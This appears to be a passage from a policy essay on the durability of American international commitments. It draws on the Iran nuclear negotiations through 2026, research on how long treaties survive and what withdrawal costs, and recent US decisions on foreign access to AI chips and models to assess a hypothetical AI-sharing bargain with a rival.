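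Western governments would have preferred that Iran destroy its newer machines or send them abroad, but Iran asked to store them. Storage would have reduced what Iran stood to lose if the United States left the deal again, much as secretly keeping a research team together would for the rival in the AI example. But Iran made its request openly, and inspectors could have counted the stored machines, so Washington could have adjusted its own terms to account for them.

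According to press accounts, the draft that the EU circulated in August 2022 would have shielded companies already working in Iran from a new president's sanctions for about two and a half years. In the AI example, a promise to continue access for two and a half years after any cancellation would raise the value at h = 0.5 from 70 to about 89, before counting any loss from the rival's own halted programme. That gain would be substantial, but it would depend on the successor keeping this promise just after cancelling the main one. The grace period in the Iran draft would also have done little for an investor such as Total, which had a twenty-year contract.

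Iranian leaders wanted to see relief work before they gave anything up. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, said in February 2021 that the United States must lift sanctions in practice and Iran must verify it. Amir-Abdollahian later explained that this meant selling oil freely and receiving the money through banks. Reuters reported in February 2022 that a draft text began with a phase in which Iran would suspend enrichment above 5 per cent while Washington helped release about $7 billion held in South Korea. The larger exchange of sanctions relief for nuclear limits would follow.

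The parties never signed, and it is hard to tell how much the missing guarantee contributed. They also disagreed about the American terrorist listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and about an IAEA investigation of uranium traces at undeclared Iranian sites. Russia delayed the talks in March 2022 by asking for assurances about its own trade with Iran, and Iran's violent response to protests that autumn made a deal politically harder for Biden. A rival would have been right to plan around Cruz's date, because the president who had left the deal returned to office in January 2025.

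### Attacks during negotiations

Trump opened new talks with Iran in April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round was due, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then restricted inspections. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as unlawful, and Iran argued that the three European countries had lost the right to use it by failing to deliver the economic benefits of the deal.

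Negotiators met again in February 2026. On 28 February, during the talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing Khamenei and many other officials. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has suggested that Iran had offered in the talks to dilute its most highly enriched uranium (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the American navy blockaded Iran. A ceasefire began in April. On 25 May, two days after Trump announced that an agreement was "largely negotiated", American forces bombed missile sites and boats in what the military called self-defence.

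These attacks gave Iran a reason for mistrust that has little to do with presidential succession. In the Vienna talks, Amir-Abdollahian had cited the 2018 exit as the reason a president's word was not enough. After the strikes of May 2026, Iran's Foreign Ministry complained of "acts of aggression" during diplomacy and accused the American ruling establishment of bad faith. Just Security also separates the two causes from the American side, tracing Iran's higher enrichment to the 2018 withdrawal but the final loss of trust to two attacks during negotiations within a year. Older grievances, such as the American role in the 1953 coup, also play a part.

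A guarantee against cancellation would have addressed the first complaint but not the second. In 2015 Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. In May 2026 it held about 440 kilograms enriched to near weapons grade, and officials insisted that the material stay in the country. Khamenei's successor, his son Mojtaba, reportedly agreed that it should stay, because sending it away could leave Iran more vulnerable to pressure or attack. This account comes from unnamed Iranian sources, but it is consistent with Iran's position. Protection for contracts or a better exit clause would not have changed that reasoning.

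Washington also doubted Iran's promises. According to Davenport and Rostampour, Trump said in May 2026 that he might accept a twenty-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, but that Iran's "level of guarantee" was too low. Iranian officials were willing to suspend enrichment for a time but refused twenty years.

### The memorandum of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a three-page memorandum to end the war and allow sixty days for negotiating a final deal. News Central Asia's *Iran and USA sign MoU to end the war* (2026) reproduces its fourteen paragraphs. The two countries promised not to attack each other or interfere in each other's internal affairs. The United States had already made part of this promise in the Algiers Accords of 1981. Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States agreed to impose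 no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

The memorandum reversed the order of the 2015 deal by putting economic relief before nuclear steps. Washington had to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports immediately and make frozen Iranian funds available under procedures still to be agreed. Talks on the remaining subjects, including Iran's uranium, would start only after both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, the end of the blockade, the reopening of the strait and the financial measures. Iran would later, at a minimum, dilute its highly enriched uranium at home under IAEA supervision.

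Iran's experience in 2018 is one plausible reason for the new order of concessions, and its hold over the strait is another. Trump said on the day of the signing that oil reserves would run out in about four weeks, according to CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers*. A rival with less leverage might distrust Washington as much and still have to make the first concession.

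The United States promised much that the president could not deliver alone. The final deal was to end all American sanctions, and the United States would work with regional partners on a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction, though the terms did not state who would pay. Orde Kittrie, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that the president lacks the authority to end every sanction. He thinks Trump might be able to waive sanctions that Congress imposed over missiles and human rights, but that ending them would probably take a new law, or perhaps a treaty, unless Iran changed its conduct. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that American officials who read the draft to journalists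 said it would waive sanctions without permanently ending them.

Lawyers could not agree on whether the memorandum was binding. Kittrie points out that words such as "undertake" and the signatures of two presidents suggest a binding agreement. But it lacks clauses on when it takes effect, how the parties settle disputes or how either can withdraw. Duncan Hollis, a treaty scholar whom Kittrie cites, called its status "decidedly murky". In this respect Iran was worse off than in 2015, when the State Department at least made its view clear.

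The last paragraph provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. If properly drafted, it would have gone further than Resolution 2231, because it could have turned the American promises into duties under the UN Charter, and a president cannot withdraw from a resolution by sending a letter. A successor who reimposed sanctions would then clearly have broken international law. However, the United States could still veto any penalty, and Congress could still override the resolution in US law, as it can a treaty.

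### The dispute over Congress's review

The 2015 review act has no expiry date, and the memorandum dealt with Iran's nuclear programme, so the act's thirty-day bar on sanctions relief seemed to apply again. The White House sent Congress the text on 18 June, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026). The Treasury issued a licence for Iranian oil sales four days later.

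Trump had seemed to welcome a review. JINSA's *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* quotes him as saying, "Send it to Congress, please." *Does Trump have to submit the Iran memorandum of understanding to Congress?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article that appears in the Dominican Republic Post, reports that he told reporters he liked the idea and asked who wouldn't approve. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had acknowledged Congress's role in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on Iran. But the administration apparently relied on a Justice Department opinion that some or all of the act did not apply, and it did not publish the opinion or its reasoning. Kittrie adds that the administration did not submit the verification report and presidential certification that the act requires. It also did not hand over the side understandings, which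 Vice President JD Vance called "gentlemen's agreements" and described as partly oral.

Lawyers who otherwise disagreed thought that the act applied. Tess Bridgeman, who advised the Obama White House and wrote the Just Security article, wanted the memorandum to succeed. She urged Congress to repeal the act because obeying it would delay relief that Iran had been promised immediately. Kittrie wanted Congress to use the act. FDD's *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026), which he wrote with Miad Maleki, a former Treasury official, argues that a deal needs congressional support to last because some of its promises depend on changes in the law. Kittrie and Maleki opposed the licence, so they raised durability partly as a way to stop it.

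They still have a point. A president who ignores a statute to deliver quickly gives his successor a legal reason to stop, in addition to any political one. But the act delays a deal while doing very little to make it last, because Congress approves a deal under it merely by failing to defeat it. A rival that wanted protection would need both houses to vote for the relief itself. Under the memorandum, the oil licence began and ended within the thirty days in which, on Bridgeman's and Kittrie's reading, the law forbade it.

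### Fifteen days of oil sales

The licence was to run for sixty days, until 21 August. FDD, a critic with a reason to stress the licence's value, estimated that it freed about 67 million barrels of stranded oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion and allowed exports worth $120 million to $135 million a day. The Treasury withdrew it on 7 July, after fifteen days. At FDD's daily rate, Iran had time to earn about $2 billion from new exports, out of a possible $7 billion to $8 billion over the full sixty days. CBS News reports that buyers could complete existing purchases until 17 July, but the money had to go into a blocked account. The promise of payment therefore first failed completely for oil that Iran had sold but not yet been paid for.

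The United States accused Iran of breaking the ceasefire by attacking three commercial ships, and bombed targets in Iran the same day. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, called the loss of the licence a violation of the memorandum. According to Kurdistan 24's *US Treasury Revokes License Allowing Iranian Oil Sales*, the missile attacks on the ships came after a one-week agreement to halt attacks in the strait expired, and Iran had consistently linked its conduct there to the release of $24 billion in frozen assets.

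An attack on shipping is a much better reason to suspend benefits than a change of president, and the case is weak evidence of how Washington treats a partner that complies. But the Americans had also reserved wide discretion. Officials insisted that the deal was "performance-based" and that they could revoke any benefit at any time, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*. They would judge Iran's performance themselves, since the memorandum's planned executive mechanism for monitoring was still unproven. If the United States offered to share AI on those terms, its rival would depend on how the Americans interpreted every incident.

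Businesses already doubted the promise. In *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised clients not to treat Iran as "open for business", because many central promises needed executive action, congressional review and sometimes new laws. Few companies will build a refinery or hire staff on the basis of a sixty-day licence. Short-term relief therefore brings mainly quick sales of existing goods, and much less of the investment that might give foreign firms and their governments an interest in keeping a deal alive.

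The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and intermittent fighting followed. In early November a London-based Arabic newspaper reported that Washington had accepted a new draft from Qatari mediators, according to *US Approves Draft Agreement With Iran Presented by Qatari Mediators* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. No agreement followed. The Democrats won the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Vance blamed their victory on the war. On 20 November Trump said that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’*.

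The next day Trump told Fox News that he wanted a permanent arrangement that would stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon even under an incompetent future president, Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump vows to make ‘permanent’ deal with Iran, prevent future nuclear ambitions* reports. Iran had raised the same problem of succession in Vienna, but Trump wanted Iran's obligations to survive later presidents and said nothing about America's. By 1 December he was no longer seeking an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*. Talks had stalled, the blockade was back in place and clashes at sea continued.

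### The price of a doubted promise

A rival in the AI bargain could copy the way Iran's demands changed. In 2015 Iran met its obligations before receiving the benefits. In Vienna it asked to receive the benefits first, and in 2026 it obtained a promise that it would. How much this helped Iran depended on the form of the benefits. An oil licence brings in money day by day, so receiving it early secured only the income from the days before Washington withdrew it. Money already in an account under Iran's control would have been much safer. Early access to American models would resemble the licence, since Washington could cut off whatever the rival had not yet used.

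Iran also became unwilling to give up enrichment for as long as Washington wanted. A rival that expects reliable access to AI for only one presidential term may offer restraint for only that long, which would largely remove the risk that an election ends the deal early. But Washington would get four years of restraint instead of twelve, and would then have to negotiate again with a rival that might have prepared for the talks to fail.

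The president who makes a promise can break it even if its term is short. Trump issued the licence and withdrew it, and he was in office for both attacks on Iran during negotiations. If a rival with Iran's experience put the chance of cancellation in years without a new presidential term at 20 per cent, instead of the earlier 5, the value of the twelve-year offer at h = 0.5 would fall from about 60 to about 39, before counting any loss from halting its own programme. A law that stopped only the next president from leaving would recover none of that value.

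The largest change was in what Iran insisted on keeping. It had exported its enriched uranium, but now offered to dilute it at home, where it could enrich it again if it had working centrifuges. Washington accepted dilution as the minimum in the memorandum, after Trump had demanded the material itself. An AI rival with the same doubts might agree to switch off its largest data centres but refuse to dismantle them or let its research teams disperse. The rival would then lose less if Washington cancelled, but Washington would get a pause that the rival could end at short notice.

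Sanctions relief is an imperfect comparison for access to AI, because Washington was offering to stop doing harm, and Iran could find other buyers for some of its oil when sanctions resumed. Iran also faced air attacks that a nuclear-armed AI rival would have much less reason to fear, so its mistrust in 2026 was probably greater than such a rival's would be. The Vienna talks are the better comparison for a peacetime bargain. Iran was already asking there for sealed centrifuges and verified oil income instead of an American president's word, three years after a single American cancellation and before American aircraft had attacked its nuclear sites.

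## Evidence on how long agreements last and what leaving costs

Paris, the atomic promise to Britain and the Iran deal all ended badly, but anyone could find three failures in the record of a country that has made thousands of agreements. To judge the twelve-year offer, a rival would want to know how often American promises end early and whether a president who abandons one faces consequences. Researchers have studied both questions with larger samples, but none tested a rival deciding whether to halt its AI programme in return for access, so their figures come from other kinds of promise.

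### Counting almost eight thousand agreements

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long American agreements last according to their legal form. He studied the 7,966 agreements signed between 1982 and 2012 that appear in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. About 400 of them (5 per cent) were Article II treaties. The others were executive agreements, most of which probably rested on authority from Congress. A fifth of all the agreements ended during the study, after 7.3 years on average.

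Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates the chance that a patient alive at the start of a period will die during it. The method includes patients who outlive the study by counting the years they are known to have survived, without assuming how much longer they will live.

An earlier draft by Nyarko sets out the full model, in which an agreement's risk of ending in year t is λ₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …). Here λ₀(t) is the baseline risk for an agreement of that age, each x is a characteristic such as being a treaty, and each b measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. Nyarko added controls in stages for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country, divided government, and either the president's share of Senate seats or a score for how easily the president could get laws through the Senate. Treaties had a significantly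 lower risk of ending in every version, and a second type of model gave the same result.

Nyarko estimated the survival of the typical agreement in his data, a Reagan-era defence agreement with Mexico. By the end of the thirty years, it had a 14 per cent chance of having ended if it was a treaty and a 40 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. His conclusion gives 15 and 50 per cent, but those appear to be cumulative hazards, which are running totals of yearly risk, not probabilities. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

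These averages can go into the earlier formula for the twelve-year offer, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year.

| | Treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending within thirty years | 14% | 40% |
| Implied chance of ending in any four years | 2% | 7% |
| Value of the twelve-year offer at that risk, out of 120 | 118 | 112 |

If the averages applied, the offer would be fairly safe in either form, and Senate consent would add only about 6 to its value. At h = 0.5 the same offer was worth 70. The averages are low partly because the list includes postal arrangements, scientific exchanges and tax agreements that no presidential candidate has promised to cancel. The list also leaves out political commitments, so it would not have included the Iran deal and might not include an AI sharing offer.

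### Why treaties might last longer

Nyarko argues that treaties last longer because they signal commitment. On this account, a president who does not mean to keep his word will not go to the trouble of winning over two thirds of the Senate. The political scientist Lisa Martin had made this argument in 2005. Nyarko tested it by comparing agreements made when the president had weak support in the Senate with those made when he had strong support. The yearly risk of ending for treaties was about 27 per cent of that for executive agreements when support was weak, and about 31 per cent when it was strong. The difference fits the theory but is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because no president in the period could pass a treaty without votes from the other party.

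Nyarko also suggests that the difference could have begun as a habit. In a short summary for his publisher, he compares the treaty to a child's "pinky promise". A child who always keeps pinky promises but sometimes breaks ordinary ones has a reason to preserve the distinction, because it lets him make a promise people will believe when it matters. On this account, the Senate's vote need not burden the president, but each president has to keep treating treaties as special. A president who leaves several treaties makes them less useful to his successors.

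Treaties may last longer because presidents send the Senate mainly agreements that both parties already like, which would last in any form. That could also explain why the gap widens when the president's support is weak, since only agreements with broad backing would then get two thirds of the vote. If this is why treaties last, making a contested AI agreement a treaty would not give it the average treaty's chance of surviving.

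Controlling for subject helps less than one might expect, because treaties make up 94 per cent of extradition agreements but only 1 per cent of defence agreements, leaving few of the rarer form to compare in either field. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, gives an example that points the other way. The disabilities convention went to the Senate as a treaty, although its supporters presented it as a statement of existing American law. Of the three agreements that one contributor to the symposium examined, it was arguably the one the White House worried about least. He suggests that presidents may risk a Senate vote when an agreement is a lower priority, and rely on existing authority when they need to act quickly.

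Hathaway preferred only agreements that both houses approve after negotiation, so Nyarko's result may not contradict her. According to Cohen, these agreements may last about as long as treaties in Nyarko's data, while agreements authorised in advance tend to end sooner. The finding is tentative because very few agreements are approved after negotiation, but it gives no reason to prefer a vote of the Senate alone to a vote of both houses for the AI bargain.

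### Does a long life show a serious promise?

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Governments often choose a fixed term and sign another agreement when it runs out. Nyarko's method counts the expired agreement in the same way as an abandoned one. For example, START I, the 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, dropped off the list after it expired in December 2009, so the data don't show that it was completed.

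Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to cover matters whose future gains were hard to predict, and far more likely to have a fixed term. The United States signed four successive agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. A survival analysis would count several of these agreements as failures, although cooperation never stopped.

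Koremenos's most relevant example for AI is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could all sign because the agreement had a fixed term, so each could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably not have joined an agreement without an end date.

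Nobody can predict what access to American models will be worth in the ninth year of an agreement, so her argument would favour a series of short AI agreements over one lasting twelve years. But the coffee countries still had their plantations when each agreement ended, whereas the AI rival would reach the first renewal with its own programme several years behind. Short terms make a promise easier to keep only if both sides can decline to renew without having lost much during the agreement.

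Nyarko's partial answer is that governments may choose a short term because they doubt each other. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019), Swaine, a law professor who worked on the *Restatement* of treaty law, replies that nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from such doubt. The State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended, so one that ran its course looks the same as one that the partner left or a newer text replaced. The list also keeps agreements that the parties ignore. Under Nyarko's method, the Paris Agreement would have counted as alive from when Trump stopped carrying it out until he formally left.

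Swaine also doubts that foreign governments pay much attention to the form. For the signal to work, a government would have to know which route the president will take before it commits itself, and he thinks this is unusual. In two of the cases scholars cite, American senators demanded a treaty. The Soviet Union did not insist on one for SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. For the 2002 treaty on nuclear reductions, Washington first proposed parallel non-binding pledges and Russia wanted a binding text, but senators were again the ones who wanted the treaty form. The Philippines did want its agreement on American bases to go to the US Senate. Washington resisted, and the Philippine Senate then defeated the agreement.

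A rival in the AI bargain could solve the timing problem by refusing to halt its programme until after the vote. Iran's 2022 request for a statement from Congress suggests that a government may start to care about American legislators once a president has broken a deal with it.

### Three arms control treaties

Nyarko's averages miss almost all of the exits that would worry a rival most. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which dates from 1972, before Nyarko's sample begins. Donald Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and then the Open Skies Treaty. Both were still in force when the sample closed in 2012, so they count as survivors.

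| Treaty | Senate's consent | In force for the United States | Later presidents who kept it | President who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 88 to 2, in 1972 | 1972–2002 | Ford, Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush, Clinton | George W. Bush |
| INF | 93 to 5, in 1988 | 1988–2019 | George H. W. Bush, Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama | Trump |
| Open Skies | 1993 | 2002–2020 | Obama | Trump |

New presidents inherited one of these three arms control treaties thirteen times and withdrew three times. That gives a reversal risk of about 0.23 at each change of president, more than ten times the average for treaties. This overstates the risk for arms control in general, because the sample includes only treaties that presidents left. Even these treaties survived ten of the thirteen changes. A rival looking at this record in 2000 would have seen no exits, since all three came later, two of them since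 2017.

Trump justified leaving the INF Treaty by accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned, an accusation the Obama administration had first made publicly in 2014. Washington also accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty. Bush left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of a violation. He said the treaty belonged to the Cold War and stopped the United States from building defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. Bush's exit is the closest of the three to an exit from an AI agreement, because a later president might well argue that the agreement suited an earlier stage of the technology, even if the rival had kept every term.

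Russia's response to the ABM exit was mixed. On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the nuclear reductions treaty that Swaine discusses. It gave Russia a binding text, but let either side leave on three months' notice, half the period in the ABM Treaty. The day after the ABM exit took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, another reductions treaty, which had never entered into force. Sixteen years later, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

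Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, a year after the United States did. But in February 2021 the two countries had extended New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, for five years. Both governments kept making agreements they wanted, which suggests that the loss of trust did not outweigh a strong common interest.

### What leaving costs the country that leaves

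*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) tests whether leaving a treaty usually harms a country's later cooperation, which one country's dealings with Russia cannot show. It uses the UN's records of every treaty that governments have registered there. After a country left a treaty, the other members ratified fewer agreements with it. This held for security, economic, human rights and environmental cooperation, and the damage spread further into other fields when the withdrawal had larger material consequences.

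Schmidt argues that governments react to their own experience of a treaty withdrawal, so the harm falls on the leaver's relations with the treaty's other members. The usual theory of reputation predicts that every government would become warier of the leaver, because anyone can see a withdrawal. Schmidt's argument is discouraging for a two-party AI bargain, because a president who cancelled it would mainly damage relations with the rival. France, Japan or India would have little reason to sign fewer agreements with Washington unless they had joined the bargain too.

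An AI cut-off could still do considerable damage to relations with the rival, because its material consequences would be large. Cutting off China, for example, might harm trade, arms control and the handling of military incidents. But a president who wanted a confrontation might not see this damage as a drawback.

Counting agreements also does not measure the value of the cooperation a country loses by leaving one, which would be the most useful thing to know. In the earlier invented example, cancelling the deal saved Washington 40, and a loss of 50 in later cooperation was enough to stop it from cancelling. A fall in the number of ratified agreements cannot be compared with that 40, because agreements differ so much in importance. Leaving may also not be the cause of the fall, since countries often leave treaties when relations are already getting worse and might have signed fewer agreements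 anyway.

A second study by Schmidt addresses causation more directly with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how treaties changed before and after a member left with how other treaties changed over the same period. Withdrawal sped up reform of the treaty the country had left, because the remaining members needed changes to keep it working. It slowed reform of other treaties, because damaged relations hindered negotiations. The design removes the effect of lasting differences between treaties, but its estimates are valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

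*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945, and linked them more to diverging aims among governments than to nationalism. Their book *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) covers 198 states and 534 organisations over more than a century. It argues that states use exit to bargain for change, and concludes that leaving harms a state's reputation and its other forms of cooperation. This is closer to the usual theory of reputation than Schmidt's account is, because the harm extends beyond the members the leaver disappointed. But an organisation usually has dozens of members, so the book's findings may apply poorly to a deal between two governments.

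A president may also threaten to leave an agreement only to get better terms. If leaders often use exit this way, the rival should expect a new president in year five to threaten to cut off its access. The rival could not easily refuse his demands because it would have halted its own programme, so it might keep its access on worse terms.

Leaving may harm the institution as much as the country that leaves. In *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) observes that some institutions decay after the United States leaves while others hold, and seeks the explanation in whether other states can take over leadership and how much authority the institution has. An AI arrangement with several suppliers of models or computing power would have a better chance on both counts than one in which American companies provided every service.

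### Do foreigners blame the president or the country?

*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) tested whether a broken promise counts against the leader or the state. Its two survey experiments, one abstract and one with a detailed scenario about a conflict between the United States and Iran, varied the past conduct that respondents read about. That conduct had a large effect on the country's reputation and a moderate effect on the leader's. The leader's record mattered more when respondents believed he had more influence over the decision.

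That result fits the earlier suggestion that a rival has more reason to judge the president when a deal depends on his decision alone. But the experiments were about resolve, and their respondents were members of the public. Officials who negotiate with Washington know far more about how it makes decisions and have more to lose by misjudging them.

People abroad also distinguish the leader from the country in larger opinion surveys. Across twelve countries surveyed by the Pew Research Center, median confidence in the American president rose from 17 per cent in 2020, under Trump, to 75 per cent in 2021, under Biden. The median share with a favourable view of the United States rose about half as much, from 34 to 62 per cent. Yet few respondents in 2021 called the United States a very reliable partner. In Pew's 2025 survey of 24 countries, after Trump's return, a median of 34 per cent had confidence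 in him and 49 per cent had a favourable view of the country.

A rival could find some comfort in this, because foreigners do not seem to give up on the United States when they dislike its president. But the surveys are a much better measure of whether foreigners like the United States than of whether they would rely on it for technology their own country had stopped developing. A swing of almost sixty points in confidence within a year is also a sign that foreigners expect a lot to change when the president does.

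Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, finds that global public support for cooperation stays largely intact when the United States leaves an institution, and considers a cascade of further withdrawals unlikely. Both help the institution survive and leave room for a later president to return. But a withdrawal announcement works mainly as a cue to the leader's own supporters, and in the American case it is most likely to weaken Republicans' support for particular forms of cooperation. A president who cancelled the AI deal could therefore turn his own voters against it, making it harder for a later president of his party to restore it.

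### When the parties disagree about the promise

*Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, from Tufts University, reports polling in which American voters already divide by party over agreements that presidents have left.

| Agreement | Republicans who supported leaving | Democrats who opposed leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 67% | 80% |
| Iran nuclear deal | 51% | 84% |
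| INF Treaty | 73% | 74% |

The INF figures give the most reason to doubt that a large Senate vote will protect a promise. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, signed the treaty, and 93 senators approved it. Thirty years later, nearly three quarters of Republicans supported leaving it. Many were probably following their party's president, as Arias's account would predict, and probably few had strong views on medium-range missiles.

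Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, has studied how polarisation affects America's standing abroad. In an experiment she published in 2022, British adults who first read about polarisation in the United States rated the two countries' relationship less favourably than those who had not. The effect was stronger on long-term questions than on immediate foreign policy. Her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) argues that extreme partisanship weakens advantages that democracies have had in foreign affairs, including steady policy and the ability to make reliable commitments.

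The British experiment probably understates how strongly an adversary would react, because Britain is a long-standing ally that shares intelligence and bases with the United States and has many reasons to expect good relations whoever wins. On the other hand, a rival's foreign ministry already knows that the parties disagree, so a paragraph about polarisation might affect it less. The experiment shows that polarisation affects foreign opinion, but not how much less a government would value an offer because of it.

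### Whether democracies keep their word better

Most evidence on whether governments keep promises comes from military alliances, where wars provide a clear test. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell examined the specific obligations in alliance treaties between 1816 and 1944 and found, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), that allies honoured them about three quarters of the time when war came. Leeds reported in 2003 that democracies were less likely than other states to break alliance commitments. She also found that violations were more likely when a state's power or political institutions had changed since it signed, and that great powers violated their commitments more often than smaller states.

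The United States therefore has one trait that favours keeping promises and one that does not. A sharing offer could add another risk from Leeds's list, because the offer is meant to apply while the leader's power is growing.

*Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, argues that elections and shifting majorities make it harder for a democracy to carry out an earlier government's promises. It found that democratic allies were less likely to help when war came. Its disagreement with Leeds comes partly from how each study counts a kept promise. Leeds looked at the specific obligations in each treaty, while Gartzke and Gleditsch looked at whether allies joined the fighting. Leeds's measure would better fit an AI offer that listed models, hours of computing and dates, and the broader test would better fit a general promise of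 partnership.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, examined how new leaders affected alliances between 1919 and 1989. It separated ordinary changes of leader from those in which the new leader drew support from different groups in society. Governments were more likely to break an alliance after the second kind of change, but this effect was weaker in democracies.

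In the United States, a handover from a Democrat to a Republican is such a change, but one from Reagan to George H. W. Bush is not. A rival could therefore use a lower h when the successor comes from the same party, which is a better guide than the single figure in the earlier formula. The reassurance about democracies is weaker because the period studied ends in 1989. Both American parties broadly supported the country's main alliances then, so it is hard to know whether the result would hold for promises that one party opposes from the start.

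An approaching election can also change the bargain before anyone cancels it. Political Science Now's *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) summarises a mathematical model in which governments negotiate knowing that voters may replace one of them. Any new talks start from the earlier agreement. In the model, the threat of turnover sometimes makes a deal more likely and sometimes prevents one, depending on how the governments' interests differ from each other's and from the voters'. A rival that expected a more hostile president might sign quickly to secure a better starting point. If it expected a friendlier one, it would have reason to keep its training runs going and wait until after the vote.

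## American offers of AI access since 2023

A rival weighing the twelve-year offer can judge it by Washington's recent record on AI as well as by uranium, climate pledges and old treaties. Since 2023 Washington has repeatedly allowed, charged for, suspended and restored foreign access to American AI. It submitted none of these decisions to the Senate as a treaty or to both houses of Congress as an agreement. Officials acted through export rules, licences, letters to companies, memoranda and presidential announcements, all of which a sitting president can change as easily as his successor can.

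| Date | What Washington offered or allowed | Form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI chips for most of the world, with limits by tier of country | Export rule | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 and formally repealed it in November 2026 |
| May 2025 | Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Understandings between governments, then licences | Two state-backed firms received large authorisations in November 2025 |
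| July 2025 | Packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign buyers | Executive order | Tighter chip licensing followed in five countries in November 2026 |
| July 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip for China, after a ban in April | Licences | Sales could resume, but Chinese officials discouraged buyers |
| September 2025 | Joint work with Britain on AI and other technologies | Memorandum | Washington reportedly suspended it in December 2025 |
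| December 2025 | Nvidia's stronger H200 chip for China | Presidential announcement, then export rule | Still available under licence in November 2026, with few orders |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals | Letters to Anthropic | Barred on 12 June, allowed again on 30 June |
| September 2026 | Talks with China on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents | White House fact sheet | The two presidents met again in November and announced further understandings |

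### Three tiers that never took effect

The Biden administration began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to some forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. This gave Gulf firms a reason to offer something in return for chips. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

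In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule. It set worldwide controls on advanced chips and on the weights of the most capable models whose developers keep them private. The United States and eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country, including Poland, India and Singapore, had a cap equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Washington offered to double the cap for any government in this middle tier that signed an arrangement with it on technology security.

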